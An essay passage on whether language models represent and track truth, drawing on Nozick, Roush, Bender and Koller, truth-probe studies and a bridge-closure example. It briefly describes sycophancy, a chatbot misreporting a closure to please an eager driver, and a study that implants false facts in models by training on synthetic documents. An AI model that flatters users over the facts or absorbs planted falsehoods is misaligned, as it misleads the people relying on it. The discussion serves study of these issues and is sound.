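In the seventeenth century, Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that grows with the masses of two bodies and weakens with the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict planets' positions would make the same advance. The network predicted the orbits very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of data for predicting the forces. If its internal states were organised around Newton's quantities, it should have needed only a few examples to predict the remaining forces correctly. Its predictions beyond those examples were poor, and software that searched for a formula behind them returned a nonsensical law.

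Good predictions without gravity are less surprising given how little the Sun's gravity bends the Earth's path in an hour. The Earth moves about 108,000 kilometres in that time. A forecaster who ignored gravity and repeated the last hour's movement in a straight line would misplace the Earth by about 77 kilometres, or 0.07% of the distance travelled. Over many steps the predicted path would drift away from the true orbit, so a good predictor has to learn the curve. But it can learn the shape and timing of each curve, as Kepler did, without representing the force that produces them.

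Othello differs mainly in what prediction requires. Predicting legal moves requires the positions and colours of the discs, so training favoured a network that kept track of them, whereas positions along an orbit can be predicted without a general law of force. The tests also differed. Li and colleagues checked whether the network used its internal board for the task it had trained on, while Vafa and colleagues checked whether a model's learning carried over to another task, which is a harder test. Training Othello models to predict moves had preserved the distinctions that mattered for prediction and blurred others, so when Vafa and colleagues trained them to reconstruct the board, some of the reconstructions had discs of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the right next moves.

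*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that forces did not emerge even after training on 20 billion tokens. Its subtitle indicates that inductive biases, the assumptions built into a network and its training, guide the world model a transformer learns. If that is right, the orbit result shows a failure of one kind of training, not a limit on networks in general. Ordinary training text also includes explicit statements of Newton's law, which the orbit network's training data did not.

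### Could relations be enough for meaning?

Othello-GPT had an internal structure that matched a board. Some philosophers and linguists think meaning consists mostly of this kind of structure. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure held that a word gets its value from its contrasts with other words in the language. French uses *mouton* for both the animal and the meat, while English uses "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat, so "sheep" has a different value from *mouton* even when both describe the same animal.

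Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied a related theory, conceptual-role semantics, to language models in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). On this theory, a state gets its meaning from its connections with other states. A state means "triangle" if it leads to "three sides", rules out "round" and plays the rest of the concept's role in thinking. The theory accounts for words such as "unicorn", which have meaning but refer to nothing. Piantadosi and Hill argue that no one can tell from a model's architecture, training data or objective whether it has meanings, because that depends on how its internal states relate to one another. The experiments on relations and boards are therefore directly relevant. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, which leaves room for aspects that depend on perception or reference.

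### Newman's objection, with four objects

The mathematician Max Newman raised the classic objection to this kind of view in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing except how many things there are, because any collection with enough members can be arranged to have any given structure.

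Suppose someone finds three sentences in an unknown language: "Bo ril da", "Da ril fen" and "Fen ril gu". They describe four towns along a river, and "ril" means "is the next town upstream of". The finder knows only the pattern, a chain of four. But the sentences also come out true of four things on a kitchen table:

| Word | On the river | On the table |
|---|---|---|
| Bo | Alder, nearest the source | cup |
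| Da | Birch | spoon |
| Fen | Cobb | apple |
| Gu | Dale, nearest the sea | key |
| ril | is the next town upstream of | is paired with, on the list cup–spoon, spoon–apple, apple–key |

The list of pairs is an artificial relation, but structure alone gives no reason to reject it. Adding more sentences doesn't help, because we can copy any further relation among the towns onto the table in the same way. Knowing that the sentences are about the towns isn't enough either. There are 24 ways to assign the four names to the towns, and for each assignment some list of pairs makes every sentence true.

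Requiring "ril" to stand for a natural relation rules out the list, but "is the next town downstream of" is just as natural, and it makes the sentences true if the names run in the opposite order. The requirement also relies on more than structure, as Newman pointed out, because the finder must already know which relations are natural. To settle what the words mean, someone has to connect them with the world. If a local explains that "ril" means "is the next town upstream of", only one of the 24 assignments works. If the local instead points at Alder and says "bo", six remain, because "ril" could still stand for any relation.

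Othello-GPT has a small version of this problem. If one rotates the board 180 degrees and relabels the squares, every legal game remains legal, so the moves alone cannot determine which corner is A1. They also don't show that the game has discs, since a 64-cell spreadsheet with the same rules would produce the same transcripts. Li and colleagues knew what the tokens stood for and supplied that connection when they trained their probe on board states.

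A defender of conceptual roles can reply that a word's role includes its links with perception and action. People learn to say "red" when they see red things, and to stop at red lights. This answers Newman, but the defender must then give up the claim that relations among words or internal states are enough. Grounding is whatever connects a word or internal state to the thing in the world that it is about. The local provides it by pointing, and the question is whether anything provides it for a language model.

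### The octopus and its critics

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on text alone cannot teach a model what words refer to. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies, though it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the people. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot help because it does not know what the words refer to.

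The practical half of this story is out of date, because current chatbots have trained on a lot of text about bears and sticks and readily answer such questions. But the argument about meaning does not depend on the octopus failing. An octopus that had overheard a thousand conversations about bears might give good advice, and Bender and Koller would still say it had learned only the form of the messages. They do allow that other data can help. Unit tests in a collection of computer programs pair the code with what it should do, and Bender and Koller accept that a system able to interpret those tests would have partial grounding. Their argument is therefore weaker against a model trained with images or verifiable rewards than against one trained only on plain text.

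Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), reply that even plain text is more than form, because it has a history. They draw on a tradition in which a word refers to something through the community that uses it. Saul Kripke observed that many people believe only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, and they are wrong, because Richard Dedekind found them first. They still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they got it through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Hilary Putnam described an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand. The line does not depict Churchill, because nothing connects the ant with him. A model's words came from people who had met Peano, read him or heard of him, so the model is more like the misinformed speaker than the ant.

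On this account, the people who wrote the text play the same role as the local on the river. If they used "bo" for Alder, a model that learned the word from them may refer to Alder too. But this kind of reference requires very little. Kripke's speakers refer to Peano even though the only thing they think they know about him is false. So even if Mandelkern and Linzen's argument succeeds, it does not show that a model understands or is accurate. A critic can also question whether a model takes part in the community's use of a name or merely reproduces it.

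In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and what it represents, matters here. A state has this connection if it carries information about something in the world and training selected it for doing so. They think post-training on human preferences can produce such states when raters reward answers for fitting the facts. Pretraining alone may also produce them in limited domains, where a network predicts better by representing what the text describes, much as Othello-GPT represented a board. They hold that cameras and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A sceptic could accept this account and still doubt much of what a model represents, because the account applies to each state separately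 and allows a grounded state to misrepresent its object.

People can also disagree about what training selected a state to represent. The state that leads from "Australia" to "Canberra" might represent a fact about Australia or what people write about Australia. Reynolds mentions a 2026 paper by Ruyant, which concludes that models represent appropriate ways of writing rather than the world. The two readings agree wherever writers are right but differ on common errors, such as naming Sydney as the capital.

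### A meaningful map can still be wrong

Suppose the defenders are right on every point about a model trained on text up to 2021. Kazakhstan had renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019, so the model links Kazakhstan with Nur-Sultan, answers correctly in either direction however the question is worded, and uses words that refer to the real country and city. In September 2022 the government restored the old name, Astana. The model's answer then became false, although its weights, relations and references had not changed.

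The tests of relational knowledge would not have detected the change. Hernandez and colleagues count their formula as faithful if it reproduces the network's answer, so it would still have scored perfectly for giving "Nur-Sultan". Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that don't change with time, which makes their questions easier to mark, but the 95–98% therefore covers none of the facts that go out of date. A map of this kind can also be wrong from the start if the mapmakers made a mistake. Reynolds accepts for the sake of argument that models' words have content and refer to things, but points out that this gives a model no way to detect that an answer has become false.

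## What would it take for a model's answers to track the truth?

A model's answer can become false without the model changing, as happened when Kazakhstan renamed its capital. Giving true answers is therefore not enough to track the truth. Philosophers have long argued about what else is needed, because people can also be right by luck.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who have a true belief and good evidence for it, but still don't know it is true. In Nozick's example, from *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), he has plenty of evidence that one of two visitors to his office owns a Ford. That visitor no longer owns one, but the other, a stranger, happens to. Nozick's belief that somebody in the office owns a Ford is true and well supported, but it isn't knowledge.

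A chatbot can be right in the same way. Suppose it reads yesterday's list of road closures, which shows the Mill Road bridge open. The council shut the bridge for work this morning and reopened it an hour before the driver asked. The chatbot's answer, "It's open", has a source, but it is true only because the work finished early.

### Nozick's conditions

*Knowledge and Scepticism* is an abridgement from Nozick's book of 1981. On its account, a person S knows that p when four conditions hold:

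1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

Nozick says that a belief that meets the last two conditions "tracks the truth". Philosophers now call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence. Becker and Black, who edited a collection on the subject, describe sensitivity as a capacity to tell the situation in which p is true from those in which it is false. Only situations close to the actual one count. If nobody in the office had owned a Ford, Nozick would still have thought somebody did, so his belief fails the third condition.

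The fourth condition rules out a stranger case. A man floats in a tank while scientists stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. He wouldn't believe this if he were not in the tank, so his belief meets the third condition. But the scientists could just as easily have given him some other belief, so it fails the fourth.

The 1981 book also makes both conditions relative to a method M. If p were false and S used M to decide whether p is true, S would not come to believe p through M. If p were true and S used M to decide this, S would come to believe p through M.

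Replacing "S believes that p" with "the system answers that p" lets us apply the conditions for tracking truth to a chatbot without deciding whether chatbots believe anything. The method that produces the answer then includes the model, the prompt and any records or tools in use. A belief usually stays the same when someone asks about it differently, but an answer is given in a single exchange, so a fair test has to ask the question in several ways.

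Suppose the bridge is open on a quiet evening, and a model answers "open" in each of three setups. With fixed weights and no tools, it fails the third condition because it would also answer "open" if the bridge were shut. It passes the fourth because it answers "open" on every similar evening when the bridge is open. With a live feed of closures, it passes both. With yesterday's copy of the feed, it fails the third condition if, in the most similar case where the bridge is shut, the closure starts tonight. In a week of stop-start work, it can also fail the fourth because the copy may show a closure that ended this morning.

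A model with fixed weights does better on old facts. If Australia had chosen another capital, encyclopaedias would have named that city, and a model trained on them would probably name it too. The answer "Canberra" can therefore be sensitive to the truth through the training text. The same model would still answer "Canberra" if the capital moved next week, but that possibility is remote, whereas bridge closures are common.

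### Probabilities instead of nearest possibilities

Chatbots sample their answers, so it is often unclear what one "would" say. Roush, in *Sensitivity and Closure* (2012), restates the tracking conditions as conditional probabilities. Writing b(p) for "S believes that p", they are

P(not b(p) | p is false) > s

P(b(p) | p is true) > t

The thresholds s and t depend on how much false positives and false negatives matter to whoever is judging. A driver taking someone to hospital has reason to set s high, because a wrong "open" is worse than a wrong "closed". Arló-Costa, reviewing Roush's earlier book *Tracking Truth* (2006), reports that it set both thresholds at 0.95.

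Roush prefers probability because similarity can pick out the wrong possibilities. When you look at a tree, a world in which a freak cosmic ray had vaporised it and taken on its appearance would differ very little from ours, and much less than one in which landscapers had hauled the tree away. But the possibility that landscapers removed it matters more to whether you know there is a tree, because it is far more likely.

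Suppose the bridge is shut on 100 of 1,000 evenings. The fixed-weights model always outputs "open". The live feed misses two of the closures because the council posted the notice late. Yesterday's copy is always an accurate record of the evening before.

| Arrangement | Right answers in 1,000 | Says "open" when open | Avoids "open" when shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 900 | 100% | 0% |
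| Live feed | 998 | 100% | 98% |
| Yesterday's copy, closures lasting five evenings | 960 | 98% | 80% |
| Yesterday's copy, closures lasting one evening | 800 | 89% | 0% |

Only the model with the live feed meets both conditions at 0.95. The fixed-weights model is right on nine evenings out of ten but never detects a closure. The model with yesterday's copy does fairly well when closures are long, because it is wrong only on the first evening of each closure and the evening after it ends. When closures are separate and last one evening, it misses each one and reports it a day late, so it is right less often than it would be with no feed, even though it can cite a source.

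Arló-Costa objects that Roush never settles whose probabilities her account uses. The problem is smaller for a chatbot than for a person, because testers can run the chatbot thousands of times with different facts and count its answers, though they still have to choose which cases to include.

Roush's *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Survival* gives a reason to care about the other evenings even if tonight's answer is right. Socrates concluded that a true belief about the road to Larissa would get a traveller there as well as knowledge would. Roush replies that the traveller might meet a misleading sophist, or road works. She models the pursuit of true beliefs as a repeated game in which nature sends a signal and a person responds. One strategy is to believe p whatever the signal, much as the fixed-weights model answers "open" every evening. Responding to the signal can do better,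 but only if the signal differs according to whether p is true. Otherwise, all the strategies do equally well. Even a model that reads yesterday's file carefully and responds sensibly has this problem on the first evening of a closure, because the file hasn't changed.

### Safety and reliability

Ernest Sosa introduced a rival condition, safety, in 1999. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) defines it as the condition that p is true in all the closest worlds in which the agent believes p. We test sensitivity by imagining the bridge shut and checking whether the arrangement still outputs "open". For safety, we imagine that it outputs "open" and check whether the bridge could easily have been shut.

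On a quiet evening with no work planned, the fixed-weights model's answer is safe but not sensitive. If the council had crews waiting and called them off at the last minute, the same answer is still true but isn't safe. The same goes for an answer based on yesterday's copy. An answer based on the live feed is safe on both evenings, provided the council posts its notices promptly.

Language models can often meet the safety condition, because many of their answers concern facts that could not easily have been different. But an answer can be safe merely because the fact it reports is stable. The driver can rely on the model's answer tonight, but the model will give no warning on the first evening that the bridge is closed.

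Plain reliability is easier still to satisfy. Alvin Goldman's reliabilism judges a belief by whether the process that formed it generally produces true beliefs. The first column of figures in the table roughly measures this, and the fixed-weights model scores 90%. Roush contrasts Goldman's condition, which concerns how a belief was formed, with tracking, which concerns how it would respond now.

### Necessary truths, inference and the choice of method

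The sum 4,718 + 2,395 = 7,113 could not have been false, so asking what a model would answer if it were false has no clear meaning. Testing for safety doesn't help, because even a lucky guess of 7,113 counts as safe. For logical truths, Roush looks at how a person's beliefs relate to one another. Someone who knows that q implies p should usually believe p when they believe q, and usually give up q when they stop believing p. GPT-4's answers about celebrities would do badly on this test because of the reversal curse. For sums, testers can change the numbers and see whether the answers change correctly.

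Nozick's conditions also have an odd result for inference. "The bridge is open" implies "It is not the case that the bridge is shut and a hacker is making the feed show it open". An arrangement with a live feed can track the first statement but not the second, because during such an attack its answer would still be that no attack was happening. Nozick rejects closure, the principle that anyone who knows p, and knows that p implies q, can know q by inferring it. He says he knows that he is sitting in Jerusalem but doesn't know that he isn't in a tank on Alpha Centauri. Wolff, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1998), notes a further consequence: a person could know "p and q" without knowing q. Many critics think this refutes the account.

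Roush restores a limited form of closure. A true belief counts as knowledge if it tracks the truth, or if the person infers it by a known implication from beliefs that do. She restricts the number of inferential steps because errors build up. If a belief's sensitivity is 0.95, and each conclusion depends on the belief before it to the same degree, the guaranteed sensitivity falls to 0.90 after one step and 0.81 after three. A chatbot that reasons from a closure notice to a route, and from the route to an arrival time, faces the same loss. In *Tracking the Evidence* (2006), Weatherson had objected that Roush's earlier version, which also combined tracking with inference, made knowledge much too easy.

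The hardest practical problem is how to describe the method. *Methods and how to individuate them* (2012) argues that sensitivity must be relative to a method. But the way we describe the method can determine whether an answer counts as sensitive. Suppose the crew that shuts the bridge always cuts the cable carrying the feed, and the software then lets the model answer from its weights. The method never produces a false "open" if we describe it as "reading the feed", but it produces one every time the bridge closes if we describe it as "reading the feed, or using the weights when there is no feed".

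Reliabilists have the same difficulty, known as the generality problem. Reynolds proposes describing the process before anyone sees how well it performs, in terms of the arrangement's parts, their connections and their history of correction. The driver needs the broader description here because the chatbot's reply looks the same however the software produced it.

### Inherited and live correction

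Roush's probabilities measure whether answers follow the facts, while Reynolds is more concerned with how they could do so. Reynolds calls an output "answerable" to a fact if a mismatch between the two can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or later withdraws.

Derivative answerability comes from the people who wrote the training text. They measured things, argued about them and corrected one another, and some effects of those corrections survive in the weights, so a model can be right about Canberra without looking anything up. Training on human text is not enough by itself, because Reynolds requires that the surviving corrections were meant to get the facts in question right. Propagandists also revise what they write, but to please an audience or a party, and a model trained on their work inherits those revisions.

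Live answerability requires a current connection through which a new mismatch between the model's output and the world can affect that output. No amount of derivative answerability provides this, because a bridge closure that happens after training cannot change the weights. Reynolds contrasts this diagnosis with the claim that chatbots produce "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech indifferent to the truth. If the problem is a missing connection, a feed of bridge closures might provide one, but a more honest attitude would not.

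On this account, models without tools should do well where text is plentiful and stable, and badly on recent events, local observations and exact quantities. Reynolds also expects training to preserve general patterns better than particular records. A model could then describe a field of research accurately but invent a quotation or a paper's authors, which are details that a reader needs in order to check the description.

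### Five features of corrective control

Corrective control goes further than live answerability, because the arrangement must be able to detect and repair a fresh error. Reynolds lists five features that this requires. In the bridge case, they would look like this:

- **Target access.** News about the state of the bridge reaches the arrangement through a working route.
- **Detectability.** The arrangement can register a mismatch, for instance by comparing a draft reply with the latest closure notice.
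- **Independence of the checking route.** The check doesn't just repeat the original error, as it would if a second model read the same outdated file.
- **Attribution.** The mismatch is specific enough to act on. "Mill Road has been shut since nine" is more useful than a low score for the whole reply.
- **Effective uptake.** The arrangement can improve the answer in time for it to matter.

Each of the five features comes in degrees, but the arrangement needs all of them to some degree, connected along one path. Reynolds describes a thermometer with a separately calibrated monitor that correctly raises an alert when the readings drift. If everyone ignores the alerts, the first four features are present but no one corrects the drift.

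It is easy to overestimate how independent a checker is of the model it checks. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies, of which 10 are wrong, and two checkers each judge 90 of the replies correctly. One checker tends to make the same mistakes as the chatbot, so it catches only one of the ten errors and wrongly flags one good reply. The other catches nine errors and wrongly flags nine good replies. The second checker is no more accurate, but it allows nine times as many errors to be corrected, with nine times as many false alarms. Reynolds therefore recommends measuring both how often a checker repeats the generator's mistakes and how often it interferes with correct answers.

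A system could lack all five features and still use words that refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen, who defend the view that models' words can refer, imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory-deprivation chamber with only a text screen. His word "Paris" may refer to Paris because of the people he got it from. But if a bridge in Paris closes and nobody types the news, he can't discover that his belief about it is out of date. Reynolds points out that Bender and Koller's octopus is limited in the same way, although Bender and Koller deny that it grasps what the words are about. Whether or not its words refer, a system that receives only messages can't correct what it says about events the messages leave out.

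### What the usual improvements can correct

Retrieval searches external documents and puts passages from them into the prompt. It can correct a wrong answer about the name of Kazakhstan's capital, but it can't supply a fact that nobody has recorded. Reynolds lists failures in which retrieval runs normally but supplies nothing useful: the index is out of date, the passage breaks off halfway, or the passage matches the question's wording but not its subject. For example, a search for the Mill Road bridge might return a notice about a Mill Road in another town.

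Tools such as calculators, databases and sensors help if the model picks the right one and uses the result. When a model runs code and a test fails, it can use the error message to find the faulty line, rewrite it and run the test again. But a faulty program can still pass an incomplete set of tests. If a model says a bridge is open, a driver's photograph of a barrier could correct that answer, though it wouldn't show how much weight the bridge can bear.

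Repeated sampling means generating many answers and keeping the most common one. This helps with scattered arithmetic errors, because correct attempts agree and mistakes tend to differ. But it doesn't give the model new information. Suppose a model without tools is asked whether a bridge is open, and it answers "open" 60% of the time and "closed" 40%. A majority vote over 101 samples will return "open" about 98% of the time whether or not the bridge is open, so the answer becomes more consistent but no more sensitive to the truth.

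Human ratings correct factual errors only when the raters know the facts or check them. Reynolds describes sycophancy as accurate tracking of the wrong target, the raters' approval.

Verifiable rewards can supply all five features during training. The checker has access to the correct result, detects a failure separately from the model, ties it to a particular output and causes a change in the weights. After release, the model relies on corrections made during training. This matters less for arithmetic than for roads, because the right answer to a sum never changes.

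The claims in Reynolds's August 2026 preprint about where each improvement should help are mostly predictions. The simpler explanation that arrangements improve when they have more relevant information may work as well. Reynolds concedes that it could also explain why retrieval would help with questions about medical guidelines, and a measuring tool with questions about a patient's current condition. But a loose enough definition of "information available" could fit any result. The more detailed account therefore has to predict how new combinations of tools and tasks will perform better than a measure of information does, with both the predictions and the measure fixed in advance. Reynolds proposes experiments to test this but reports no such results from real systems.

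### Is it still the model that tracks the truth?

A sceptic may object that crediting the arrangement with tracking the truth doesn't show that the model does, since the feed tracks the bridge and the model only repeats the feed. Reynolds borrows from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "extended mind" thesis, on which outside resources such as notebooks can be part of a cognitive system, but adds that an arrangement need not be a thinker. The account therefore doesn't settle whether anything in the arrangement knows that the bridge is open.

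Testers can separate the model's contribution from the feed's by keeping the feed and swapping the model. If one model misreads "closed to lorries" as "closed", or ignores the notice and answers from its weights, the difference in results is due to the model. A model may also be disposed to answer "closed" when it receives a closure notice, and it has this disposition even on days when nobody sends one. The disposition belongs to the model alone, and most of the feed's value depends on it. But it would lead the model to follow false notices too, so the sceptic is right that the weights by themselves don't track whether the bridge is open.

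### People who rely on testimony

People also depend on what others tell them. Nobody alive today witnessed Dante's birth in Florence, so a rule that disqualified models for lacking direct perception would also disqualify most human knowledge of history.

Live access to testimony can even make a model's answers less accurate. Nozick discusses a case from Gilbert Harman in which newspapers report a dictator's death, and then all the media falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and still believes the truth. Nozick says this person doesn't know that the dictator is dead, because he would have believed the denials if he had heard them. A model whose training text ended between the report and the denials would be in the same position. Connecting it to the news could turn its true answer into a false one, so the independence of the sources matters as much as access to them.

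People do have some advantages over models. They can often remember who told them something, ask again or go and look, and they usually retain what they learn. Reynolds adds that a person who tells someone something ordinarily takes responsibility for it, whereas a model learns from the text such exchanges produce without taking part in them. These advantages depend on the situation. A driver who heard last night that a bridge was open, and has no phone, is no better informed than a model with yesterday's file until they see the barrier closing it.

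## Do models represent what is true, and does that govern what they say?

A chatbot whose prompt includes the latest notice that a bridge is closed can still tell a driver that the bridge is open, perhaps because the driver sounds eager to cross. More information would not prevent this mistake. Some philosophers expect such mistakes because they think language models are indifferent to truth.

### The charge of bullshit

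These philosophers call the output of chatbots "bullshit", a word that Frankfurt (1988) made a philosophical term in *On bullshit*. He took its essence to be "indifference to how things really are". A liar must think he knows the truth because he wants to lead someone away from it, whereas a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers and their divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think he is a patriot, not to deceive them about American history, and he doesn't care whether what he says is true.

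Some of a chatbot's statements may well be true. But Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy and still be fake because of how it was made, so high accuracy doesn't refute the charge that a chatbot bullshits. Frankfurt also thinks people can't avoid bullshit when they have to talk about things they know nothing about. A chatbot that answers every question is often in that position, especially if its developers used tests that reward guessing.

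*Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) gives a short version of the argument that language models bullshit. A model calculates which word is likely to come next, so when it names the capital of Canada it doesn't care whether the answer is right: "There's nothing there to do the caring." Other defenders of this claim distinguish hard bullshit, which aims to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which only lacks concern for truth. They argue that chatbots produce at least the soft kind, because a chatbot either has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to tell the truth, or has intentions that come from its design, and its designers wanted convincing, human-like text.

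The claim about a chatbot without intentions is conceptual, so no experiment could count against it. It also applies to the printer wired to a thermometer, so a chatbot could be a soft bullshitter in this sense and still track the truth. The claim about design is partly empirical, because training can produce things the designers didn't specify. Researchers can test whether anything inside a network distinguishes true statements from false ones and, if so, whether the network's answers depend on it.

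### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers run a network over statements they have labelled true or false and record its activity, usually at the last token. They then look for a direction in those numbers that separates the two groups. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights has 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Suppose instead that a network has only two, x and y, with these values:

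| Statement | (x, y) | True? | Score 4x + 2y | Score 2y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (2, 1) | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Latvia | (−2, −1) | No | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | (2, −1) | No | 6 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Latvia | (−2, 1) | Yes | −6 | 2 |

A simple method subtracts the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones. With only the two statements that lack "not", this gives (2, 1) − (−2, −1) = (4, 2), so the probe computes 4x + 2y and classifies positive scores as true. It gets both of those statements right but both negated ones wrong, because it relies mainly on x, which records whether the two place names belong together. With all four statements, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), the direction is (0, 2), and the probe classifies all four correctly.

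Even this better probe doesn't show that the network uses y. Suppose the later layers answer "yes" to "Is that correct?" whenever x is positive. The probe would still read the truth perfectly from y, but y would have no effect on the answer. We could discover this only by changing y, as Li and colleagues changed the discs in Othello.

Another problem is that the labels are based on facts about the world, not on what the network has learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A person can check a map and label this false, but a network whose training text never mentioned Bissau has no basis for classifying it. Similarly, a network trained in 2021 might still represent "The capital of Kazakhstan is Nur-Sultan" as true, although the city was renamed Astana in 2022. A truth probe therefore detects,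 at best, what the network's training supports.

### How general is the truth direction?

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports the best-known positive result. Marks and Tegmark gave networks simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded activity from the parts that influenced the output. Linear classifiers trained on this activity, called probes, separated true statements from false ones, even on topics and sentence structures they hadn't been trained on. A probe that had learned only which cities go with which countries couldn't do that, so the result suggests that networks have a general representation of truth.

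*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that how well a probe identifies true statements depends on which layer it reads. The study probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion weights and scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, a probe trained on statements about cities was nearly perfect from the fourth layer. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, its AUC on statements containing "not" was close to 0, which means it almost always rated false statements above true ones, like the 4x + 2y probe in the table. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same city statements handled negation well. Probes from the later layers also pointed in similar directions, which suggests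 that the signal becomes more stable as the network processes a sentence.

Poulis and colleagues then tested harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such lists of five cities reached an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. For equations with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, even a probe trained on such equations reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct.

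The low score on the equations is hard to interpret. A network can't represent an equation as false if it hasn't worked out the answer, and it had no chance to write out any steps. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the models' answers, so the score could reflect poor arithmetic as much as a missing representation of truth. The city lists are better evidence of a limit, because the 0.82 shows that the network's activity did contain information about whether those statements were true, but a probe trained on shorter lists couldn't detect it.

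A probe trained on one-step sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 transferred well to statements about cities, with an average AUC of 0.96. Sums and statements about cities share almost no words, so a signal common to both is unlikely to be just an association between words.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction that separated true from false was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. Such questions also improved the transfer from two-step sums to city facts, raising the AUC to 0.96. The truth signal therefore depends partly on the task given in the prompt and isn't a fixed label stored with each fact.

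### Statements that are neither true nor false

The probes described so far must sort every statement into true or false, even if the network has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled them "neither". They tested 16 open models, each with about 3 to 14 billion weights, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

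Probes built to separate only true from false often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false, even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let them abstain when they were uncertain. These probes also transferred poorly from one subject to another. When asked directly, a model tended to overuse one answer. For example, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion weights chose "false" too often.

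Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe uses every token in a statement instead of only the last, and learns separate directions for true, false and neither. It was more accurate and transferred better. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, so activity that looks less true doesn't necessarily look more false. Many earlier failures may therefore have come from the probes rather than the networks.

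The "neither" result needs some caution because a probe could be detecting strange words like "Staakess" rather than the network's lack of information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented statements are only a stand-in and suggest using facts from after a model's training. The model should have no information about those facts, even though all the names are familiar.

### The same fact in a different form

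If a model represents a statement as true, a spelling mistake in it shouldn't make much difference. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took true and false statements and added typing errors and stray punctuation, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They also trained new probes on each altered version, so a low score couldn't be due to a probe having seen only the unaltered statements.

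The study measured how unfamiliar a statement was to a model by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On simple statements in their original form, probes of the 8-billion-weight Llama model had an AUC of at least 0.96. As the alterations raised perplexity, the AUC fell. It also fell on three harder sets of questions, and about as quickly on questions that the model had answered correctly. A correct answer on a benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's underlying representation is robust to such alterations.

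Haller and colleagues conclude that truth representations rely on superficial resemblance to the training text. Their evidence that the representations are fragile is strong, but some of their results don't fit this explanation. Translating the statements lowered the probe's AUC considerably without measurably raising perplexity. Performance fell less on some initially unfamiliar topics, such as electrical engineering, than on familiar ones such as American history. Adding "not" to the statements lowered performance only a little once the probe had trained on negated statements.

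Typing errors remove information, so people also find garbled sentences harder to judge. Translation is a bigger problem for the view that models have a general representation of truth, because a French sentence about Paris contains the same fact as the English one, apart from occasional mistakes by the translation software.

Larger models were not clearly more robust. With one type of probe, the Llama model with 70 billion weights had the steepest decline and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion had almost none. When Haller and colleagues instead asked the models whether each statement was true, larger Llama models were slightly more robust. None of these studies probed the leading commercial models, because outsiders can't read their internal activity.

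### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models and tested how deeply the models held them. A deeply held fact should affect answers to questions several steps removed from it, survive challenges, and resemble genuine knowledge when measured with a probe.

Stating a false fact in the prompt didn't make models treat it as genuine knowledge, and neither did editing their weights directly. Training them on many machine-written documents that presented the fact as true often did. But when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world, it remained brittle, and probes could distinguish it from genuine knowledge.

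The successful implants are a worrying sign for the use of probes as truth detectors. If enough documents contain the same plausible falsehood, the network can come to represent it much as it represents a truth. The failures to implant absurd claims are more encouraging. If a model stored each claim separately, absurd claims should be as easy to implant as plausible ones. That they are harder to implant suggests that new claims have to fit with a large body of other knowledge.

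### Does the signal affect what a model says?

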